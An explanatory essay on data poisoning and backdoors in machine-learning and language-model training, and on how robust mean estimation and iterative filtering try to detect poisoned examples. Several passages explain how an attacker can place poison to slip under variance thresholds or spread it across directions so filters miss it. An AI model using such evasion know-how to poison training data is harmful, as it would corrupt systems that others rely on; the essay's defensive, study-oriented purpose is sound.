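# Can Robust Mean Estimation Filter Poisoned Examples out of AI Training Data?

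## Poisoned data and the problem of a trustworthy average

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots learn from examples, many of which come from the open web or from the system's own users, and anyone who can contribute examples can try to change what the system learns. A *poisoned example* is one that an attacker has inserted or altered for that purpose. Robust mean estimation is the statistical study of how to compute an accurate average from partly corrupted data. It looks like a natural tool against poisoning because an example that changes a model presumably differs from clean data in some way, and a good average gives a point from which to measure that difference.

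The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than a day on Twitter because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported in January on a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect.

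### What attackers want

Surveys from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sort the attacks by three goals. The crudest is to lower the model's accuracy across all inputs until it is useless, which is Poison Fountain's aim. In an older case that NIST describes, researchers sent a spam filter spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to count those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. The victim usually notices this kind of damage because ordinary accuracy figures fall.

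Other attackers want wrong outputs on a few chosen inputs and correct ones everywhere else. Someone once submitted slightly altered samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal would misclassify that family.

The remaining goal is a *backdoor*, behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the first such attack, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Backdoored models can score well on clean test data, so measuring accuracy may not reveal the attack. The attack also need not be large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number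 of poisoned documents required hardly grows with the size of the training set.

### Where averages come in

Training a neural network consists largely of taking averages. The network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights *w*. For each training example *i*, calculus yields a gradient ∇Qᵢ(w), a vector with one entry per weight, which points in the direction that would increase the error on that example fastest. Gradient descent averages the gradients of *n* examples and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, write the step as

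w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/n) · Σᵢ ∇Qᵢ(w(t)),

where η sets the size of the step. A poisoned example enters this sum on the same terms as any other, and if its gradient is large enough it can dominate the step, which is why some defences put a robust average in place of the plain one.

Many methods for detecting suspicious examples also rely on averages. The usual defence against poisoning is *data sanitisation*, which means removing whatever looks anomalous and training on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a version called the L2 defence, in which the defender computes the centroid of each class (the average position of its examples) and discards the examples farthest from it, perhaps the outermost 5%.

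The defender has to compute the centroid from data that already contains the poison. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters, using a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When the defender had the true centroids, which no real defender has, none of their attacks pushed the test error above 4%, even with poisoned examples equal in number to 30% of the clean ones. When the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size shifted the centroids, and with them the region that counted as normal, and the error reached 40%. With 5% or less of poison, the estimated centroids still worked well enough on this dataset.

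### Spread and direction

Understanding how an attacker moves an average, and how a defender might notice, requires a way to describe spread in several dimensions. For example, the four points (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4) have mean (5, 3). Subtracting the mean from each point gives (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The variance of the first coordinate is the average of its squared deviations, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the second coordinate has the same variance. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average of the products of their deviations, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise together. The *covariance matrix* Σ is the square table of these numbers, with the variances, both 2.5, on the diagonal and the covariance, 1.5, in the other two places.

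The variance along a slanted direction is the ordinary variance of the points' positions after projecting them onto a line in that direction. Along the rising diagonal, the four positions are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, with variance 4. Along the falling diagonal, they are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, with variance 1. For any direction *v* of length 1, the variance is vᵀΣv, so the points don't have to be projected again for each new direction.

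An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the stretch factor is its *eigenvalue*. Multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix above gives (4, 4), so (1, 1), which points along the rising diagonal, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the largest variance in any direction, and its eigenvector points in that direction. In this example, the largest variance can't be seen from either coordinate alone, because each has a variance of only 2.5.

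### What the adversary may do

Theorems about corrupted data must specify precisely how the data can be corrupted. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, set out the standard models, in all of which an adversary controls a share ε of the data, called the *contamination fraction*. In Huber's model, which dates from the 1960s, the adversary can only add bad points. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution, and a share ε comes from any other distribution, which the adversary chooses without seeing the clean sample. Under *strong contamination*, the adversary inspects all *n* clean points, then replaces up to εn of them with any points it chooses. Because it can delete points, it can bias the mean by removing the largest values on one side, without leaving any strange points behind.

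Real poisoning usually lies between the two. Steinhardt and colleagues assume an attacker who has seen the clean data but can only add to it. They reason that submitting a product review is easy, while altering stored reviews requires breaking into the system. Theorists prefer to assume strong contamination because a guarantee that holds under it also covers weaker attackers.

An *inlier* is a clean point at a typical distance from the rest. An *outlier* is either a corrupted point or a clean point that lies far from the rest.

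### Why the obvious remedies fail

The *mean shift* is the distance between an estimated mean and the mean of the clean data. With the plain sample mean, a single point can make this shift arbitrarily large. Moving the point (7, 5) in the example above to (47, 45) changes the mean from (5, 3) to (15, 13), and moving the point farther would change the mean even more. The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the contamination fraction above which it has no error guarantee, and for the sample mean it is zero.

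A single extreme point is easy to catch by discarding whatever lies very far out and averaging again. This works tolerably in two dimensions but not in high dimensions, where clean points also lie far from the centre. Suppose the clean points follow a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, so that each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of *d* squares that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √d. With d = 10,000, nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre.

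An attacker with ε = 5% could put every poisoned example at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. This point's distance from the centre is √10,000 = 100, so it passes any distance check that the clean data passes, and none of its coordinates is unusual on its own. But the poisoned examples all shift the mean in the same direction, so it moves by 5% of 100, or 5 units, while the clean data has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In general, the shift is about ε√d. Anderson and Phillips (2025) use tight clusters like this as one of the harder tests in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*.

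In one dimension, the median limits the damage from such attacks. If 5% of the values are corrupt and all lie above the centre, the median moves to roughly the 53rd percentile of the clean values, an error of 0.066 for a standard bell curve, no matter how extreme the corrupt values are. In 10,000 dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately does worse than the sample mean against the cluster at (1, 1, …, 1). The cluster lies above the centre in every coordinate, so all 10,000 medians err by 0.066 in the same direction, and the combined error is 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, give the general argument that an error of order ε in each of *d* coordinates adds up to one of order ε√d.

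They show that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, grows in the same way. In the example, the geometric median is about 5.3 units off.

The Tukey median, which the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1975, avoids this problem by judging a candidate centre in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. Each cut through a candidate divides the data in two, and the candidate's score is the smallest share of points that any cut leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the candidate with the highest score. Against the cluster at (1, 1, …, 1) its mean shift is at most about 0.13, because the poison adds 5% to one side of a cut however far it is from the cut. For Gaussian data the error is of order ε in any dimension. This guarantee depends on symmetry. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) studies distributions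 that every cut through the centre splits evenly. For these, the breakdown point is 1/3 when the adversary can only add points and 1/4 when it can also remove clean ones.

The main obstacle to using the Tukey median is the time it takes to compute. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact algorithm for the general case, and the best known methods take time exponential in *d*. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that combines one-dimensional medians along a finite grid of directions, but the grid also has to grow exponentially with *d*. If it had 2ᵈ directions, a hundred dimensions would require about 10³⁰ of them. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) put the gradient of a modern network at more than 2³⁰ dimensions, about a billion.

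Until 2016, known estimators were either fast or accurate, but not both. That year, Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. Their algorithms use the covariance matrix. In the running example, neither a distance check nor a check of each coordinate detects the cluster. But along the diagonal from the centre to (1, 1, …, 1), the clean points have a variance of 1 and the poisoned ones sit 100 units out, which raises the total variance in that direction to about 476. The largest eigenvalue reveals the attack, its eigenvector gives the direction, and a computer can find both without trying every direction.

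### Estimating the mean is not identifying the poison

Diakonikolas and Kane require an algorithm to deal only with "consequential outliers", the ones that can move the estimate significantly. In the case of the cluster, that means finding the poisoned examples. But suppose the attacker scatters the same 5% of poison at distance 100 in random directions. Each poisoned point then looks just like a clean one, and telling them apart may be impossible even in principle. Their effects on the mean almost cancel, however, so an estimator can keep all of them and still return an excellent mean. The filtering method also discards clean points along with bad ones, and the proof needs only that it remove more bad points than clean ones.

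None of this is a defect for someone who wants an average, but cleaning a training set is a different problem. NIST describes sanitisation as removing the poisoned samples before training begins, and for Koh and colleagues the ideal result is a dataset close to the clean one. A poisoned example that leaves the mean unchanged may still teach a network its trigger, since the network trains on the examples and not on their mean. Even when training uses averages, such as averaged gradients, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might still succeed by biasing each step only slightly. The theorems of robust mean estimation bound the mean shift, but defenders usually want to know which examples are poisoned, and an estimate with a small mean shift can leave all of them in the training set.

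## Why a limit on variance limits the damage

The cluster of poisoned examples at (1, 1, …, 1) moved the mean and also raised the variance along one direction. A small share of points can move the mean only by lying far from it, which also adds variance.

### The central inequality

Each point has a position along any given direction. Suppose the clean points, a share 1 − ε of the data, have their mean at 0, and the poisoned points, the remaining share ε, have their mean at distance D. The attacker has then moved the overall mean from 0 by Δ = εD.

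The variance of the combined data has three parts: the spread of the clean points around their own mean, the spread of the poisoned points around theirs, and the gap between the two means. The clean mean lies εD from the overall mean and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)D from it, so the gap contributes

(1 − ε)(εD)² + ε((1 − ε)D)² = ε(1 − ε)D².

The other two parts can't be negative, so the total variance is at least this large. Substituting D = Δ/ε gives

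variance ≥ (1 − ε)Δ²/ε.

If the largest variance in any direction is λ, it follows that

Δ ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. With ε = 5% and a largest variance of 2, the poison cannot have moved the mean by more than about 0.32. For the cluster, D was 100, so the gap alone accounted for 0.05 × 0.95 × 10,000 = 475 of the total variance of about 476.

If the variance is low, the mean shift must be small, but the variance can be high without a large shift. If the attacker split the cluster in two and put the halves on opposite sides of the centre, the variance would still rise by about 500, but the mean would not move. An estimator that reacts to variance would then discard points even though the plain average was already fine.

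### Resilience to deleted points

The calculation above compares the overall mean with the mean of the clean points that remain in the dataset. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also shift the clean points' mean by deleting some of them. For example, if one lottery ticket in a hundred pays 10,000 and the others pay nothing, the average ticket is worth 100. An adversary who deletes the winning 1% leaves a dataset of zeros, whose mean and variance are both 0.

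Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, named the property that limits this kind of damage. A set of points is *resilient* at level ε, with radius ρ, if deleting any share of the points up to ε moves the mean by at most ρ. At level 1%, the lottery has a radius of 100, as large as its mean.

A set of points is resilient if its variance is limited. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, deleting a share β of the points moves the mean by at most σ√(β/(1 − β)). The proof uses the central inequality again, with the deleted points in place of the poisoned ones. The lottery has a standard deviation of 995, so deleting 1% of it can move the mean by at most 995 × √(0.01/0.99) = 100, which is exactly how far the mean moves in that example.

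Steinhardt and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any set that is resilient at level one half, with radius ρ, contains a core of at least half its points whose variance is at most 288ρ² in every direction. The constant 288 is large but does not grow with the dimension.

### Two large subsets must nearly agree

A defender does not know which points are clean. Steinhardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which Alice adds poisoned points to a clean set and Bob has to estimate the clean mean. Suppose Bob receives 1,000 points, of which 900 are clean and have variance at most σ² in every direction. He looks for any set of 900 points that meets the same limit. He knows such a set exists, because the clean points qualify, but he may find a different one.

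Bob's subset and the clean set each leave out 100 points, so they have at least 800 points in common, which is eight-ninths of each. Both sets are resilient. The mean of the shared points therefore lies within σ√(1/8), or 0.35σ, of the clean mean, and equally close to the mean of Bob's subset. The two means are at most 0.71σ apart. For any ε below one half, the same steps give

mean shift ≤ 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)),

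which is about 0.2σ when ε is 1%.

Bob's 900 points may include all 100 of Alice's, but those points cannot have moved the subset's mean far.

Bob cannot try every choice of 900 points out of 1,000, since there are more than 10¹³⁹ of them. Practical algorithms reach an error of the same order by repeatedly removing points that lie far from the rest along the direction of largest variance.

### The attacker's allowance

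No estimator that assumes only a limit on the variance can guarantee an error smaller than order σ√ε. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, derives limits of this kind from pairs of situations that produce the same data. For example, suppose every clean point lies at 0 and an attacker places a share ε of the data at σ/√ε. Now suppose instead that there is no attacker, and a share ε of the clean data naturally lies at σ/√ε, with the rest at 0. The clean variance in the second case is (1 − ε)σ², which is within the limit of σ².

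Both cases give the defender the same dataset, in which the distant points may be poison or rare but genuine examples. The true mean is 0 in the first case and σ√ε in the second, so any estimator must be wrong by at least half of σ√ε in one of them. Collecting more data does not help, because the new data has the same ambiguity. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) contrasts this with classical statistics, where the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the lower limit as σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) up to a constant factor, which has the same form as the bound from the overlap argument. No estimator could improve on Bob's strategy by more than a constant factor.

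An attacker can place poisoned examples as far out as σ/√ε in a single direction and add only ε(1 − ε)σ²/ε to the variance, which is just under σ².

| Contamination fraction ε | Allowance σ/√ε | Mean shift σ√ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2σ | 0.32σ |
| 1% | 10σ | 0.1σ |
| 0.1% | 32σ | 0.03σ |
| One in a million | 1,000σ | 0.001σ |

The smaller the fraction ε of poisoned examples, the farther each one can lie from the mean without breaking the limit on variance. Souly and colleagues found that attacking a language model takes barely more poisoned documents when the training set is larger, so as training sets grow, ε falls and each poisoned example can lie farther out.

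A shift of 10σ along one direction is also hard to detect from a point's overall distance from the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, clean Gaussian points lie about 100σ from the centre. A poisoned example with ordinary noise in every coordinate plus the 10σ shift lies about 100.5σ away.

How much of the allowance an attacker can use depends on the clean data and the defender's threshold. If the clean points have variance σ² along the attacked direction, the attack nearly doubles it, and a defender who knew the clean variance exactly would notice. But the theorems assume only an upper limit on that variance, and the defender usually has to leave some room above it. The method in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli, 2020) needs a cap of at least 1.5σ². The attacker does best in directions where the clean data varies little, because almost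 all of the permitted variance is unused there. In practice, the protection also depends on whether σ is small, which the theorems take as given.

### What stronger assumptions buy

A defender who knows more about the clean data can leave the attacker less room. Diakonikolas and Kane express this through a condition called *stability*. They first rescale the data so that the clean distribution has variance 1 in every direction. A set is then (ε, δ)-stable if, after the removal of any share ε of its points, two things hold in every direction:

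- the mean of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean;
- their average squared distance from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

Resilience covers only the mean. Stability adds a condition on the variance, which strengthens the central inequality. Before, that inequality used only the fact that the spread of the clean points can't be negative. In a stable set, the clean points account for nearly all of the expected variance of 1, so the poisoned points can account for little more than the excess. Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* proves that if the largest variance of the contaminated data in any direction is 1 + η, the mean shift is at most of order δ + √(εη).

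How much this helps depends on δ. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, δ is of order √ε, so δ²/ε is a constant. The condition on the variance then rules out very little, and the error is again of order σ√ε. For *sub-Gaussian* data, whose tails in every direction shrink at least as fast as those of a bell curve, δ is only of order ε√log(1/ε), because the most extreme fraction ε of the points lies only about √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean. For example, deleting the top 1% of a bell curve moves its mean by 0.027 standard deviations, whereas a variance limit alone allows a shift of 0.1. If 1% of the points are poison placed 10 standard deviations from the mean, they raise the variance from 1 to almost 2, while the stability condition allows a change of order ε log(1/ε), or about 0.05 if we ignore the constant factor.

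The next table compares the smallest possible errors under several assumptions, again without constant factors. A bounded fourth moment limits the average fourth power of the deviations in every direction, which makes very distant points rarer than a variance limit does. In general, if the *k*-th moment is bounded, the smallest possible error scales as ε^(1−1/k).

| What the defender knows about the clean data | Order of the smallest error | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.1% |
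|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.032σ |
| Bounded fourth moment | σε^(3/4) | 0.032σ | 0.0056σ |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021σ | 0.0026σ |
| Exactly Gaussian | σε | 0.01σ | 0.001σ |

The Tukey median is slow to compute but has an error of order ε on Gaussian data. The fast algorithm of 2016 has an error of order ε√log(1/ε), even when the data are exactly Gaussian. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove the extra √log(1/ε) factor.

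To get these smaller errors, the defender has to measure excess variance, which requires knowing the clean variance in each direction. A defender with a contaminated dataset seldom knows that, so defences against poisoning tend to rely on the weaker guarantee. Lee and colleagues, who average gradients robustly during training, bound the mean shift by a multiple of the clean data's largest standard deviation. They assume that the clean gradients are (5ε, δ)-stable, with δ within a constant factor of that standard deviation, and their proof requires ε to be below 1/12.

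### When half the data is poisoned

The bound from the overlap argument grows without limit as ε approaches one half. At one half, Alice can add an exact copy of the clean set, shifted by any distance. Bob then sees two clouds of points with the same shape and cannot tell which is the original. Any single answer he gives may be wrong by at least half the shift, so no estimator that returns one answer can have a breakdown point above one half.

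This limit can matter even when poison is rare overall, because many defences compute a separate mean for each class. If a training set has 100 classes of equal size and the attacker gives every poisoned example the same label, poison that makes up 1% of the dataset is about half of the examples with that label.

*List-decodable* estimation returns a short list of candidate means instead of a single answer, and guarantees that at least one is close to the clean mean. The share of clean points, q, may now be well below one half. Steinhardt and colleagues show why a short list is enough. They collect non-overlapping resilient subsets, each with at least qn/2 points, until no more can be found. There can be at most 2/q of them. The clean set must share many points with at least one of these subsets, because otherwise its unused points would form another. By the overlap argument, the mean of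 the subset that shares those points is close to the clean mean. For the two identical clouds, the list would contain a mean for each.

The candidates are much less accurate than the estimates available when most of the data is clean. With a variance limit, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives a list length of order 1/q and an error of order σ√(log(1/q)/q) for the best candidate. For q = 10%, ignoring constant factors, that means about ten candidates, the best of which has an error of at most about 4.8σ. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) gave the first practical algorithm for this problem.

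A longer list can give more accuracy if the clean data is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that the shortest list that achieves an error of at most r has a length that is the exponential of a constant times log²(1/q)/r², where q is the fraction of the data that is clean. This length does not depend on the dimension, but it grows very fast as r shrinks. If the constant were 1 and a quarter of the data were clean, an error of 0.5 would require about 2,200 candidates and an error of 0.1 more than 10⁸³.

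The defender still has to choose a candidate from the list, and can do so with a few trusted examples. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, divided by r². For the list of 2,200, it is about 30, again ignoring constants and in any dimension. Without trusted examples, the defender cannot tell which candidate is the clean mean, and the attacker may have constructed some of the others.

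### Why the sample must grow with the dimension

Even without poison, the average of *n* points differs from the true mean. The error in each coordinate has variance at most σ²/n, so over *d* coordinates the expected squared distance is at most dσ²/n, and the error is about σ√(d/n). No estimator can improve on this rate in general. Kamath divides a robust estimator's error into this sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulates, and a "cost of contamination" that more data doesn't reduce.

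Keeping the ordinary sampling error no larger than σ√ε takes about d/ε points. Reaching the smaller error possible with sub-Gaussian data takes about d/ε² points, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is one million points in the first case and 100 million in the second.

A sample that is too small also makes the measured variance misleading. Suppose a defender has only 1,000 clean points from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions. Each point lies about 100 units from the centre. In the direction of any one point, that point alone contributes 100²/1,000 = 10 to the variance, and the other 999 together contribute about 1. The measured variance in each of these 1,000 directions is therefore about 11, although the true variance is 1, so all of them would look suspicious to the defender even though no point is poisoned.

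When clean data has only a variance limit, a few clean points can lie very far out, at distances around σ√(d/ε), and can inflate the measured variance. The theorems therefore guarantee only that a large part of the clean sample is stable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia proved in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that such a part exists except with exponentially small probability.

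The estimators treat the remaining clean points as outliers. Their share, the *sampling slack* α, raises the error bound in the same way as poison does, so Deshmukh and colleagues use ε + α in their bound instead of ε. The slack is of order (d log d)/n, which is about 0.7% before constant factors for n = 1,000,000 points in d = 1,000 dimensions.

The constants in such proofs can be very large. Liu and colleagues bound the distance to the mean of the inliers by about 7.7σ√(ε + α). Their theorem requires about 33 billion points to guarantee a slack of 1% in 1,000 dimensions. This number probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

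The defender needs fewer data points if they know that most coordinates of the mean are zero. In *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues give an algorithm for Gaussian data whose mean has at most *k* non-zero coordinates. It needs about k² log d/ε² points. With a million dimensions, ten non-zero coordinates and ε = 10%, this is about 140,000 points, compared with 100 million for a mean that could point in any direction.

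## Iterative filtering, step by step

In *iterative filtering*, Bob starts with the whole dataset and removes outlying points in rounds, each time along the direction of largest variance, so he doesn't have to search through every large subset. The 2016 version needed impractically large samples. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reduced that requirement in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) and ran the filter on a laptop with data in hundreds of dimensions.

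### One round of the filter

Suppose the defender knows only a variance limit and has rescaled the data so that σ = 1. The algorithm is then:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Compute the largest eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector *v*.
3. If λ is at most 9, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along *v*, and call the largest of these distances *a*.
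5. Draw a random number Z between 0 and 1, with larger values more likely (the density is 2z). Remove every point whose distance is at least Z·a, and go back to step 1.

Each round removes at least the farthest point, so the process must end. A point at distance *t* is removed if Z is at most t/a, which has probability (t/a)². The cut-off is random because clean data that is only assumed to have bounded variance can include distant points, and for any fixed cut-off there are datasets in which most of the points beyond it are clean. Another version avoids randomness by multiplying each point's weight by 1 − (t/a)² instead of removing points.

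If the clean data is sub-Gaussian, the defender knows roughly how many clean points to expect beyond each distance. The filter can search for a distance beyond which there are at least four times as many points as clean data could supply, and remove those points. It also stops at a lower threshold, 1 plus a term of order ε log(1/ε). The cut-offs from the proof were so cautious that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore tuned the cut-off by trial until the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data, which requires a good guess of ε.

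### Why more poison goes than clean data

The eigenvalue λ is the average of t² over all n points, and each point is removed with probability t²/a². The expected number of removals is therefore nλ/a², and the poisoned points' share of that number equals their share of the variance along *v*.

Clean points can't account for much of that variance. In the proof, their variance around their own mean can be as high as 2, which leaves room for sampling error. Measuring from the contaminated mean instead adds the square of the mean shift, which is at most of order ελ by the central inequality. When λ is above 9 and ε is small, these two terms total less than a quarter of λ, so the filter removes, on average, at least three poisoned points for every clean one.

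The ratio can be much better than that. If the poisoned cluster is at (1, 1, …, 1) in 10,000 dimensions, the poisoned examples lie 95 units from the contaminated mean, and the clean points have an average squared distance of 26 from it along the same direction. The first round removes every poisoned example and, on average, 26/95², or 0.3%, of the clean points.

A single round can still delete many clean points if the draw of Z is low. To bound the loss over the whole run, Diakonikolas and colleagues add the number of poisoned points still present to twice the number of clean points deleted so far, and show that this total does not rise in expectation. They conclude that, with probability at least 5/6, the filter deletes clean points amounting to at most 9ε of the dataset. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned (ε = 1%), this bound allows the filter to delete clean points amounting to 9% of the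 dataset.

### What the stopping rule certifies

Once λ is at most 9, the central inequality limits the mean shift to order √ε whichever points remain, even if they include all the poison. Suppose 1% of the data is poison, all of it 28 standard deviations out in one direction. The variance in that direction is 0.99 + 0.0099 × 28², or about 8.8, so the algorithm stops in its first round without removing any poisoned examples and returns the plain average, which is off by 0.28.

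The code accompanying the 2017 paper uses a lower threshold for Gaussian data, 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), where τ is the contamination fraction the defender expects. At τ = 1%, the threshold is 1.14, and the same cluster would pass only if it were within about 3.9 standard deviations of the clean mean.

The filter also deletes some genuine points. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans and ran a related filter that estimates a covariance matrix. It removed most of the noise, but also some of the real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, so the researchers consider it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. In a training set, this would mean losing rare but genuine examples.

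### Two clusters, one direction at a time

Each round acts on a single direction, which Deshmukh and colleagues try to show is a weakness. In their example, the clean data is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and 20% of the dataset is poison, split equally between clusters at (√50, √50, 0, …, 0) and (√50, −√50, 0, …, 0). Both clusters are exactly 10 units from the centre, about as far as the clean points. According to the paper, iterative filtering can identify one such cluster, but may remove many clean points when there are two.

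If the sample is large enough for sampling noise to be negligible, the variances are:

| Direction | Mean shift | Variance from clean points | Variance added by poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1.41 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Second axis | 0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Any other axis | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The largest variance is along the second axis, where the two poisoned clusters lie on opposite sides of the mean and have not shifted it. The first round projects the points onto that axis. Every poisoned example lies √50 ≈ 7.07 from the mean, and practically no clean point lies as far out. Because both clusters are at the maximum distance, the filter removes them whatever the value of Z. It removes a clean point at distance *t* with probability t²/50, which averages 2%. Removing the poisoned examples also removes the shift they caused along the first axis. In the second round,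 the largest variance is about 1, so the algorithm stops.

The filter works well on this example, although it never checked the direction in which the mean was wrong. The second cluster helped the defender. If the attacker had put all the poison at √50 on the first axis and filled in the other coordinates with random noise, the largest variance would have been 8.8, so the algorithm with a threshold of 9 would have returned a mean that was off by 1.41.

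The number of clean points lost depends on the removal rule. Lee and colleagues' pseudocode for the standard filter removes a point with probability t/a instead of (t/a)², which would delete about 11% of the clean points in the same round. When Deshmukh and colleagues ran the example with 1,000 points, the filter's estimate was 0.131 away from the average of the clean points. Deleting about 12% of the clean points at random would cause an error of that size. So the filter may have removed quite a few clean points, as the paper warned, but its estimate was still close to their average.

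Because the filter checks only one direction per round, it does poorly when poisoned points lie in different directions. Suppose the attacker splits the same 20% into ten pairs of small clusters. Each pair lies on its own axis, with one cluster on either side of the centre at a distance of about 10, and each pair is slightly farther out than the one before. The variance along each axis is about 2.8, above the Gaussian threshold of 1.97 for τ = 20%. In each round, the clusters on the other axes have a distance of 0 along the top direction, so the filter doesn't remove them. With the (t/a)² rule, each round removes one pair and about 1% of the clean points. The filter therefore needs ten rounds and deletes nearly a tenth of the clean data, even though the pairs never moved the mean.

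### Scoring many directions at once

With poison in *d* perpendicular directions, the filter may need *d* rounds. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, avoid this by scoring each point on all directions together. Each eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with variance λⱼ, receives the weight

exp(κλⱼ) / Σₖ exp(κλₖ),

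and a point's score is the weighted sum of its squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors. The setting κ determines how strongly the weights favour directions of high variance. At κ = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by *d*. As κ grows, the top eigenvector takes all the weight, and the score becomes the one that the ordinary filter uses.

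The name comes from the derivation of these weights. They maximise κ times the average variance plus their *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The matrix version of entropy comes from quantum physics.

The next table gives the scores for the two examples above. The middle column uses κ = 4 after dividing all the variances by the largest, as the authors recommend in practice.

| Example | Plain distance (κ = 0) | Entropy score (κ = 4) | Top direction only |
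|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters: poison | 0.82 | 16.8 | 50 |
| Two clusters: average clean point | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Ten pairs: poison | 1.0 | 6.6 | 100 for one pair, 0 for the other nine |
| Ten pairs: average clean point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Plain distance fails in both cases. With two clusters, it ranks the poison as more normal than the clean data, because the poison shifts the mean towards it. The top direction alone separates two clusters very well but misses nine of the ten pairs. The entropy score works for both. In the ten-pair example, the clean scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, so a cut-off of 3 would remove all ten pairs in one round and almost no clean points.

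The removal argument still works because the average score equals the weighted average of the variances. Clean points contribute at most about 1 to that average, so when it is much larger than 1, most of it comes from poisoned points. The full algorithm also adds up the covariance matrices from recent rounds when it sets the weights, so that successive rounds cover different directions. Dong and colleagues prove that about log²d rounds are enough. For d = 10,000, that is about 85 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The total running time is proportional to the size of the dataset, *nd*, apart from logarithmic factors, while the ordinary filter can take time proportional to *nd*².

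They also tested how well the scores identify outliers, which is closer to what a defender against poisoning wants. In one test, the inliers were numerical representations of words from a Sherlock Holmes novel and the outliers came from Wikipedia articles. In another, the outliers were photographs with an artificial dead pixel. Over a wide range of κ, the entropy scores ranked outliers above inliers more reliably than plain distance or the top direction did.

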